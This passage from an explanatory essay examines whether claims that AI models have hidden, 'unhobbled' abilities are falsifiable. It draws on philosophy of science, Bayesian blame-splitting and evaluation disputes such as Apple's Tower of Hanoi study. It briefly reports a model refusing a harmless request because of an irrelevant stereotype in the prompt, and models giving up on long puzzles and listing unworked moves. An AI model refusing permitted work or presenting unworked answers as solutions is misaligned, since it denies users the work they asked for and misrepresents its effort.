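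His remedy was that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the theory as a whole more testable, so that the theory rules out more than it did before. The Neptune hypothesis met this standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of a failure to meet it, the Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without specifying what these people had done or what to expect next. Popper did allow scientists to attribute a measurement to error if it can't be repeated. By the same reasoning, a tester who reruns a benchmark after a server crash isn't protecting a theory from refutation.

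The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, and Popper himself misapplied it. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but Michelson and Morley's experiments failed to show the effect they expected from it. FitzGerald and Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. Popper used this as an example of an unsatisfactory rescue, with no falsifiable consequences. In a later footnote he admitted his mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out. The shrinking was testable, though less so than Einstein's special relativity, and Popper now suggested that a rescue can be more or less ad hoc. A critic should therefore try to work out what testable consequences an excuse about prompting would have before calling it unfalsifiable.

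### How long can a defender go on?

Imre Lakatos thought that Popper's standards would have condemned some of the best science. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, astronomers had no instruments good enough to measure the shift until 1838. They kept the theory anyway, and they were right to, because the shift is real but tiny. Lakatos also defended the astronomers who kept Newton's theory through decades of trouble explaining Mercury's orbit, even though in that case the theory did turn out to be wrong.

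In a BBC radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws. Around this is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust when observations don't fit. A Newtonian who sees a planet off course will check the assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, and may propose an undiscovered planet, long before doubting Newton's law of gravity.

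Lakatos judged adjustments by whether they lead people to facts that nobody expected, as they do in a progressive programme. Halley used Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when the comet would return, and his prediction proved right after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, people change the belt only to accommodate what they already know. Lakatos also used Marxism as his example. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, and they devised an explanation only after it came in Russia.

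Unhobbling fits this description fairly well. Its hard core is the latent-generality claim, and the constraints make up its protective belt. Lakatos would have seen nothing wrong with an engineer who responds to each failure by adjusting the belt. He also would not have given much weight to Aschenbrenner's silence about what result would change his mind. He remarked that some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists if asked under what conditions they would abandon their theory.

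Lakatos would have asked what researchers learned by blaming a constraint. Suppose they blame a model's bad arithmetic on having nowhere to write its working. They might then predict that its errors will grow with the number of digits, that written working will remove most of them, and that it will not improve the model's spelling. If all these predictions came true, the researchers would have learned something about the model. But if they name a constraint only after each failure, and it explains only that failure, their research programme is what Lakatos called degenerating, however many constraints they name.

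Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a research programme. He said that new programmes may need decades, and that it isn't dishonest to stay with a degenerating one as long as its record is public. He also held that nobody refutes a theory without offering a better one. His standard suits historians, and perhaps researchers choosing what to work on, but it doesn't help a safety tester who has to decide this month whether a model's failure at a dangerous task means it can't do the task.

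Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, doubted that any such standard separates science from the rest. He pointed out that Popper's criterion admits flat-Earthers, astrologers and people looking for Big Foot, provided they name some observation that would change their minds. He also rejected other proposals, such as that scientific claims are well tested or that science makes progress. Some recognised sciences have gone long periods without progress, and some scientific hypotheses are ad hoc. Laudan recommended dropping words like "unscientific" and asking how well founded a belief is. Massimo Pigliucci disagreed in a reply, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a revival of the debate since.

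His advice is still useful to both sides of this dispute. A critic who has shown that a claim is unfalsifiable still has to show that there is little reason to believe it. Proponents still need evidence for a claim after they make it testable. For example, the claim that GPT-2 will pass the bar exam if asked politely is falsifiable, but there is little reason to believe it.

### Dividing the blame

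Probability theory can be used to estimate how much of the blame for a failure belongs to the model and how much to the test. John Dorling in 1979 and Michael Strevens in 2001 worked out versions of this approach using Bayes' rule. You list the possible situations, multiply the prior probability of each by the chance that it would produce the result you saw, and rescale the products so that they add up to one.

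In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model has a certain ability (H) and whether the test is fair (A). Before running the test, the evaluator gives H a probability of 0.60 and A 0.70, and treats them as independent. The model then fails the test.

| Situation | Probability before | Chance of failing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, fair test | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
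| Has the ability, unfair test | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| Lacks the ability, fair test | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.266 | 0.469 |
| Lacks the ability, unfair test | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.118 | 0.208 |

Adding the two rows in which the model has the ability gives a new probability of 0.32 for H, and adding the two rows with a fair test gives 0.51 for A. The failure has therefore lowered both probabilities. The evaluator now thinks the model probably lacks the ability, but also that the test is about as likely to be unfair as fair, which is a good reason to examine the test.

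If the evaluator reruns the same test and the model fails again, H drops only from 0.32 to 0.29, because any flaw in the test is still there. A second failure is much stronger evidence if the evaluator first removes the suspected constraint, such as a short output limit, and is then 95% sure that the test is fair. In that case, H falls to 0.04.

Someone else might also start with H at 0.60 but think the test almost surely unfair, with A at 0.10. After one failure, this person's H falls only to 0.56, because nearly all the blame goes to the test, which protects the belief. If the person is equally suspicious of every new test, it takes nineteen failures in a row to bring H below 0.05, while the evaluator needed only two. A single pass would raise this person's H to 0.92. This person gives great weight to passes and almost none to failures, as Aschenbrenner does in his reading of GPT-4's results.

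This reasoning is consistent with the rules of probability, but anyone who holds these numbers must have expected the model to fail, at odds of about seven to one. Someone who confidently predicted a pass, and decided only after the failure that the test had been 90% likely to be unfair, has changed the starting numbers instead of applying Bayes' rule. Testers should therefore ask a believer in a hidden ability, before the result comes in, how likely the test is to be fair. If the answer stays at 0.10 after the testers have fixed everything the believer complained about, they can ask what is still wrong.

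Gershman uses Strevens's simpler version, which assumes that the model can't fail if it has the ability and the test is fair, and is certain to fail otherwise. The new probability of H is then H × (1 − A) / (1 − A × H). This gives 0.31 with the evaluator's numbers and 0.57 with the suspicious person's, so the simplification makes little difference here. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and prefers Dorling's. Gershman concludes that people can hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, without wishful thinking, if they start with a strong belief and have plausible auxiliaries to blame. On this account, an "ad hoc" hypothesis is just one that was improbable beforehand but would explain the result very well if it were true. The hypothesis that Neptune existed would have fit that description before Galle observed the planet.

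The weak point is the source of the numbers, since nobody measured the 0.70. Deborah Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that the Bayesian reconstruction doesn't solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. She argues that scientists often do solve it, by testing the auxiliaries separately. The last column of the table of assumptions lists such checks for a language model. A Bayesian can accept most of this, since the fall to 0.04 depended on good evidence that the test had become fair, and an evaluator would use separate checks to justify the 0.95.

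### Too much blame and too little

Researchers who use language models in their work face the same choice. Political and social scientists, for example, use models to classify texts or to stand in for survey respondents. Writing for them in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ask what a researcher should conclude when a model fails on the first attempt, the second or the fiftieth. They start from the same asymmetry as Gwern's maxim.

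There are four possible root causes when a model fails a task. The task may be beyond any language model, in which case the researcher needs a different tool. It may be beyond this particular model, in which case others are worth trying. The model may be capable but held back by its post-training, for example when it refuses a harmless request because the prompt mentions an irrelevant racial stereotype. Or the researcher may be prompting it badly. Small changes in wording or order can alter the results a good deal, and a prompt that works for one model often doesn't work for another.

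Argyle and colleagues warn against two mistakes. Overinterpretation means taking a low-level fault, such as a poor prompt, as proof that language models can't do the task. In the invented example, this amounts to setting A to 1, which drops H from 0.60 to 0.07 after a single failure. Underinterpretation means treating a model that is wrong for the task as if it only needed a better prompt, and spending time and money on an improvement that may never come. In the example, this amounts to setting A close to 0.

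One of their own examples shows how easy it is to overinterpret a failure. They list counting the letter r in "strawberry", which several models have famously failed to do, among the tasks beyond any language model. But the usual explanation is that a model receives the word as a few tokens instead of ten letters, which is a fault in how the text reaches the model. A model that first writes the word out letter by letter can get round it.

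Argyle and colleagues advise researchers to rule out the other causes before claiming that language models in general can't do something, and to publish the details of failures as well as successes. They want at least the name of the model, the date, how the researchers accessed it, settings such as the token limit and the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the complete prompt. They also ask editors and reviewers to reward researchers for reporting early failures, so that other teams don't repeat them. With these details, a reader who suspects that the token limit caused a failure can raise it and run the test again. Researchers still lack a reliable way to tell which of the four causes is at work, and Argyle and colleagues suggest that social and computer scientists work together to develop tests for this.

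## What happened when a blamed constraint was removed?

People who blame a constraint for a model's failure often don't test that explanation. In four well-known disputes between 2020 and 2026, however, somebody removed the constraint and checked whether the model then succeeded. The disputes were about nonsense questions, a set of hard test tasks, autonomous agents, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

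### How many eyes does the sun have?

Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) tested how human GPT-3 seemed after OpenAI opened it to outsiders that year. The model did well on simple factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. It also gave straight answers to absurd questions, such as that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Lacker's prompt was a series of questions with straightforward answers, starting with one about life expectancy.

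Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that the prompt was to blame, because GPT-3 was only continuing a text and nothing in Lacker's text suggested that the "AI" in the dialogue would ever object to a question. Cammarata added two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction telling GPT-3 to answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then began to flag nonsense questions. He hadn't tried many prompts, and he might have been lucky.

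Arram Sabeti tested the idea on new questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He wrote a longer prompt with eight sensible and five nonsensical examples, and set GPT-3 to always pick the most probable next word. It sorted 29 of 36 sensible questions and 14 of 15 nonsense questions correctly. The score on sensible questions matters because a model that replied "yo be real" to everything would have caught all 15 nonsense questions. The nonsense question GPT-3 missed was how to calculate the volume of a square. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions concerned things it couldn't have known, such as the password to Larry Page's email.

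GPT-3 wrongly labelled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt that began with "how" were nonsense questions, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works. GPT-3 then explained how a hard drive works.

His totals are a little generous, though. He counted the hard drive question as a success because GPT-3 answered it correctly after the repair. He also left out eight sensible questions he had made by rewording his nonsense examples, such as how to spackle a wall or why Hawaii has so many rainbows. GPT-3 labeled six of them as nonsense, so it had evidently picked up partly on the wording of his examples in the prompt.

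Two years later, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected instead that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones (Davis, 2022). He predicted that it would say "yo be real" to sensible questions that people rarely ask. He allowed a third answer, "I don't know", for sensible questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and he reported all of the roughly 25 questions he tried.

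Davis's prediction came true in three cases, where GPT-3 said "yo be real" to a sensible question, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. But it answered most of the odd questions with "I don't know", including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. If it had been sorting purely by how unusual a question was, it should have said "yo be real" to those too. When Davis repeated some of the questions without the "I don't know" option, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had declined. He concluded that it did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and that his sample was very small.

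Cammarata blamed the prompt only after GPT-3 had failed, but it was a good excuse. It implied that GPT-3 would flag nonsense it had never seen if prompted to, and GPT-3 mostly did. Cammarata was right that the prompt mattered but overstated how well GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense.

### Twenty-three tasks that models had failed

Sabeti chose his own questions, and Cammarata chose which failure to fix. A 2022 test avoided both problems by starting from a list of failures. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of them. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested how models would do on the remaining tasks if they could write out their reasoning.

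BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks chosen by fixed rules, which *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists. The rules first excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, too few examples, no scores from human raters, or answers that a program couldn't mark as a choice or an exact match. They then excluded every task on which the best reported model already beat the average rater. Some of the remaining tasks were about ordinary language and knowledge, such as recommending films, and others were closer to algorithms, such as evaluating logical expressions.

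Before this test, researchers had already named the constraint, which was that models had to answer at once. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* also suggested that removing it would help most when the task was hard and needed several steps, the model was large, and larger models had so far done little better on the task than smaller ones. This was only an intuition from earlier experiments, but people could check it.

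With chain-of-thought prompts, PaLM, a Google model, beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did so on 17. One task that improved was Web of Lies, which asks whether somebody is telling the truth, given a chain of statements about who lies. With ordinary prompts, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, no better than guessing. With chain of thought, its score rose from about 45% for the smallest version to about 100% for the largest. The January paper had predicted a large gain on this sort of task.

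These numbers are evidence about whether removable constraints cause most failures, because the list of failures and the add-on were chosen before anyone counted. By this count, they did for Codex but not for PaLM. A better prompt might have let PaLM succeed at more of the tasks, but that is a new claim that needs its own test.

Beating the average rater also doesn't always require the ability a task is supposed to measure. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to the benchmark, points out that models could solve some of the original tasks by shortcuts. In one, the model has to name a shape from drawing instructions, and the answer is "triangle" whenever the instructions contain three line commands. The original benchmark also left out everything a program couldn't mark easily, such as writing a good letter, so its 23 tasks are not a fair sample of what people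 see models get wrong.

### Goals and memory for chatbots

In 2023 many people thought GPT-4 could carry out long jobs by itself if it had goals and a memory. Developers built scaffolds such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI that supplied both and kept the model working through a task list it had written. People named the constraint before they removed it, and their expectation was clear even though nobody put a number on it.

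Developers gave language models goals and long-term memory, but the resulting agents mostly disappointed people. One author on an online forum wrote in 2024 that, a year earlier, language models had seemed very smart and general, and seemed to need only those additions to be really impressive. The results weren't that good, and the models also failed at tasks that seemed basic for something so smart, so the author decided to question that first impression.

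The author admitted that this wasn't really a coherent argument, but it is a reasonable response to a failed prediction. The failure is evidence against a general ability but doesn't rule it out, because the scaffolds may have been bad.

One commenter thought unhobbling claims were probably unfalsifiable. The commenter argued that software companies often take years to deliver what they promise, so nobody should expect the first published attempts to succeed. The commenter also said people could call whatever eventually worked "scaffolding" in hindsight. Critics of unhobbling usually make this point, but this commenter was confident that scaffolds would work.

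The author answered by defining "scaffold" to exclude any breakthrough that produces a better model. Under that definition, the claim that scaffolds will turn a given model into a good agent can be falsified.

Agents have since improved enough that, by late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, using scaffolds with memory and tools. Because the models are also newer, this doesn't show that the GPT-4 of 2023 already had the ability, but running it in a modern scaffold could test that. The commenter was right to expect agents to improve with time, but goals and memory alone did not turn the models of 2023 into capable agents.

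### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported the most widely discussed failure of this kind. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles that could be made larger step by step while the rules stayed the same.

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, and the first holds a stack of disks ordered from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move without using tools, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The researchers collected 25 answers from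 each model at each size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. The other models also collapsed at some size. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, made no real difference. Once the puzzles were too large for them, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

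Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, publicised the result. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he pointed out that the artificial intelligence pioneer Herb Simon had solved the puzzle with a computer in 1957, and that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn to do it.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the design of the experiments. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, did most of the writing. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an error-ridden joke, since its creator had admitted that it began as a joke. The early version did contain errors, including a miscount of the tokens per move, but its arguments could still be sound, and other people could check each one.

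### A puzzle with no solution

One of Lawsen's objections was plainly right. It concerned River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen noticed that Apple kept adding pairs while the boat still held only three people. Mathematicians have proved that no solution exists for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, so Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that had no solution.

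In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They described the larger puzzles, which have no solution, only as "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They also replied that most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only eleven crossings.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then reran the test using only solvable puzzles. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are long but simple, because two complete pairs can row over and one can row back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 trips without separating an actor from their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist. The correction therefore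 removed one of Apple's examples of performance collapsing as puzzles get larger, but a real weakness remained on small puzzles that need careful search.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen also argued that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write. A move takes about ten tokens, and most of the models could produce up to 64,000 tokens. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. So the limit explains any failure at thirteen disks or more, and Apple removed those sizes from its revised paper. As Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens.

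Lawsen concedes this and suggests instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. Some had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Another researcher who repeated the test saw something similar with nine or more disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct procedure, and then listed the wrong moves without working them out.

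This explanation deserves some suspicion because it appeared after the previous one had failed, but it can be tested. If length puts the models off, they should do better when they have to write only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro by repeatedly asking for the next few moves from the current position. They ran the test ten times for each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks, where they made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

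Another proposal was that models make rare, random slips, which are bound to ruin a long answer. If a model gets 99.99% of its tokens right, the chance that 10,000 tokens in a row are all correct is only 37%. But slips at a steady rate would make accuracy fall gradually. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a model that succeeds 75% of the time with seven disks should succeed about 56% of the time (75% squared) with eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from somewhat under 80% to almost zero.

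Shojaee and colleagues also tested the role of chance by turning off the randomness in how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, picks its words. The model then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when randomness was on. They added that the first mistake usually comes early, at about move 40 or 50 of the 255.

The models might also fail because they lose track of where the disks are. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a program that moved one disk at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. This should have let the models handle more disks if keeping track had been the problem, but they handled fewer. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating the same moves from there. The researchers tested only two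 models and ran each test once, so the size of the drop isn't reliable, but there was no sign of improvement.

### Code and voting

Two other changes did lead to success on the Tower of Hanoi. In one, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. There were too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a standard student exercise and appears all over the internet.

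For the same reason, it shows little about how well models reason. Shojaee and colleagues compared it to a student complaining about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Marcus made the same comparison, but he also counted the programs as support for his own view, since he has long argued that neural networks need to work together with conventional code. Proponents of unhobbling can also count them as support, because the models succeeded once they were given the missing tool. The two sides agree on what happened, but not on whether the ability belonged to the model or came with the tool.

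A harder test needs a problem whose solution no model can have memorised. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, made random logical formulas with many terms and had models find the terms one at a time. At each step the model gets the terms found so far and some new data, and it has to cancel the effect of the known terms to find the next one. Each step takes more calculation as the list of known terms grows, but the model always has the information it needs.

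Without code, the models' chance of finding the next term collapsed as the list grew, sooner for small models than for the most advanced ones. Koplow and colleagues did not see the same collapse when the models could write and run code, even in small models. So the explanation that models fail at long calculations because they have to do them in their own text passed a test on a new problem. The test also supports the sceptics' important point that unaided models of 2026 still break down when a calculation gets long enough.

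The most striking success didn't involve the model writing code. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model. Their scaffold calls the model afresh for every move and provides only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because those are more often wrong, and keeps calling the model until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

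Voting works because mistakes are rare and mostly don't repeat. Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If p is the chance of a correct answer and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 0.999 and k at 3, a wrong answer wins on about one move in a billion, and the chance of a perfect run over the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Some moves were harder than this calculation assumes, and one took 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution had no errors.

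Apple's researchers had given their models a strategy too, and it hadn't helped. Dellibarda Varela's team had asked for only a few moves at a time, with prompts that, like Apple's standard ones, gave the rules but no strategy. That hadn't helped either. The scaffold combined a supplied strategy with short steps and added voting. Meyerson and colleagues report that the strategy they supplied is the one models most often suggest when they have to choose for themselves. They also found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as the number of disks increased. The trouble came from making many moves in one long answer without anyone correcting the mistakes.

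### When an excuse deserved credit

Whether people named the constraint before or after the failure mattered surprisingly little. The enthusiasts for agent scaffolds named theirs beforehand, and it turned out not to be the main problem. Lawsen named the impossible puzzles afterwards and was right, as anyone can confirm by checking the proof. The excuses that earned credit had consequences that people could check separately from the failure that prompted them, as with Sabeti's new questions or Koplow's formulas. The excuse about output length failed at eight disks, but it was also specific enough to test and deserves some respect for that.

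These cases probably overstate how often the blamed constraint was the real cause, because people seldom publish fixes that don't work. The failed attempts on the Tower of Hanoi were published largely because Apple's paper was famous enough to make them interesting. Suppose 100 people each try to fix a different failure and 10 succeed. If all 10 publish but only 5 of the other 90 do, two thirds of the 15 published reports will be successes, even though only one in ten attempts worked.

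Researchers can avoid this by choosing the list of failures in advance and reporting on all of them, as Suzgun and colleagues did with 23 tasks. Their counts, 10 tasks for PaLM and 17 for Codex, are a better guide to how often one add-on helps than any number of striking successes, at least for tasks of that kind.

| Failure | Blamed constraint | When people named it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
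| GPT-3 answers nonsense questions | The prompt didn't invite objections | After | It will flag nonsense if the prompt asks | 43 of 51 questions sorted correctly, but 6 of 8 look-alikes wrong |
| 23 hard BIG-Bench tasks | No room for written steps | Before | Large gains on hard tasks with several steps | PaLM beats the average rater on 10, Codex on 17 |
| Chatbots can't do long jobs alone | No goals or memory | Before | Scaffolds will make them capable agents | Mostly not, with the models of 2023 |
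| River Crossing with six or more pairs | The puzzle has no solution | After | Models will do better on solvable puzzles | Up to 100 pairs solved, but trouble with 4 and 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi with eight disks | The answer is too long | After | Asking for a few moves at a time will help | No real improvement |
| Tower of Hanoi with eight disks | Models lose track of the disks | After | A program that reports positions will help | Earlier collapse |
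| Tower of Hanoi with eight disks | No code | After | Models can write a program that solves it | Nearly always, for 15 disks, in a few trials |
| Tower of Hanoi with eight disks | Nobody corrects the mistakes | After | One move per call, with voting, will prevent errors | 20 disks solved without an error |

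## How can releasing an ability be told apart from adding one?

If someone pastes the answers to a history exam into a model's prompt and the model passes, the prompt has supplied the answers rather than brought out a latent knowledge of history. If a model fails because half the questions arrived as garbled text, and passes once someone repairs the file, the repair has let it use knowledge it already had. In both cases the model itself stayed the same and its score went up. Most of the disputed add-ons, such as worked examples, code, a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or another round of training, fall somewhere between these two cases.

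Whether unhobbling claims are unfalsifiable depends a good deal on which add-ons count as releasing an ability. If every add-on that works counts, then "the ability was there all along" follows from any success, however much the add-on contributed, and the claim of latent ability is empty. By that standard, a pocket calculator can do your tax return, since it gets the right result when an accountant presses the keys. If no add-on counts, a model can be judged incapable on the basis of one clumsy prompt. Proponents need a rule for sorting add-ons that they are willing to apply before they know which ones work.

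### Babies, chimpanzees and grammar

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who say "swimmed" or get lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses. They know the grammar but have slipped or run out of working memory. English speakers who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lack the knowledge itself.

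Psychologists tell a hidden ability from a missing one by getting around the suspected constraint and testing again. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which might mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed babies puppet shows, which require no hand control, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. The same method can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so most of the failure remained after researchers removed the vocal constraint.

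The researchers changed how they measured the babies' understanding of gravity. This is a very clear case of release, because the puppet shows didn't teach the babies anything about gravity.

Something similar is possible with language models. A model gives a probability to every possible next word, and researchers with access to these probabilities can read them directly. To find out whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, they can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they can ask the model in words which of the two should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these approaches on six models from Google and OpenAI, using tasks about word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The probabilities generally did as well as the answers or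 better. The answers agreed less with the probabilities as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that the model hasn't learned the grammar. They did not train the models or give them hints, so their result is good evidence that a gap between ability and performance can exist. The gap they found is narrow in scope, though, because the models were small or old by present standards, and the researchers supplied both sentences and only checked which one scored higher.

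### Three ways to fail at something you can do

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, extend the distinction to language models in general. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so they don't have to decide whether a model "knows" anything. They complain that researchers often suspect a model passed without competence but seldom that it failed despite having it. Aschenbrenner tends to do the opposite. They list three factors that can make a competent model fail.

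A model may fail a test because the task demands something besides the ability being tested. One team found that people handled long sentences with nested clauses better than models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

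The model may also get too little computation. One experimental model refines its internal state over a variable number of steps before it answers. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars. With a few steps it favoured "jars", and with more steps but no new information it favoured "glow sticks".

The last factor is interference between mechanisms inside the network. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A network could develop a general method and still get new problems wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

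Millière and Rathkopf propose a rule for task demands. A demand is auxiliary, meaning that failing it doesn't count against the ability being tested, if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of that ability. The rule works well for grammar, since judging a sentence in words is plainly different from following the grammar. It works less well in a dispute they describe about analogies between strings of letters, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ." Models did well at these, but their scores dropped when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, which the two took as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the earlier success, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models do badly without running code.

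It is unclear whether counting positions is independent of seeing the analogy. With an unfamiliar alphabet, working out which letter comes two places later is a large part of applying the analogy. But someone who loses count halfway has surely still seen the point of the puzzle. The rule can't settle this, because people must first agree on what the ability includes before they can use it. The two sides could agree on that, but they would have to do so before anyone shuffled the alphabet.

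### Katzir's denial

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, thinks the distinction doesn't apply to language models. In the lecture *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, Katzir (2026) argues that separating competence from performance best explains human mistakes, but that language models' "errors are competence errors". People who stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran" can usually sort it out with more time, which shows that they already had the knowledge. When Katzir asked an older version of ChatGPT to think longer about a sentence like this, its answer was just as confused.

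That is a fair test, but later models don't fail it in the same way. Reasoning models are designed to do better with more thinking, and even the older PaLM mastered the Web of Lies task once it could write out its steps. Katzir could answer that a model with room to write is a larger system than one without it. But people also use pencil and paper to work out nested sentences, and we don't usually conclude that their knowledge of grammar comes from the paper.

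Katzir's other argument is harder to answer. People can tell whether a sentence is grammatical apart from how likely it is. "The key to the cabinets were missing" is likely but ungrammatical, while "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is grammatical but very unlikely. According to Katzir, language models output only probabilities and have no separate notion of grammaticality. If so, Hu and Levy's measurements show only that a model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, not that it can tell the sentence is grammatical. Comparing sentences that differ by a single word reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

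Katzir is mainly arguing against the idea that language models explain how people learn and use language. A model could fail as a theory of the human mind and still have a hidden ability to work with spreadsheets, so Katzir's denial weakens unhobbling claims less than it seems to. But it does shift the burden of proof. Proponents who want to call a failure a performance error have to show that the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed.

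### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have long analysed abilities with a conditional. You can swim if you would swim when you tried, so you don't lose the ability by sitting on a sofa. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies this analysis to machine learning, defining a capability as something a model would reliably do if it tried.

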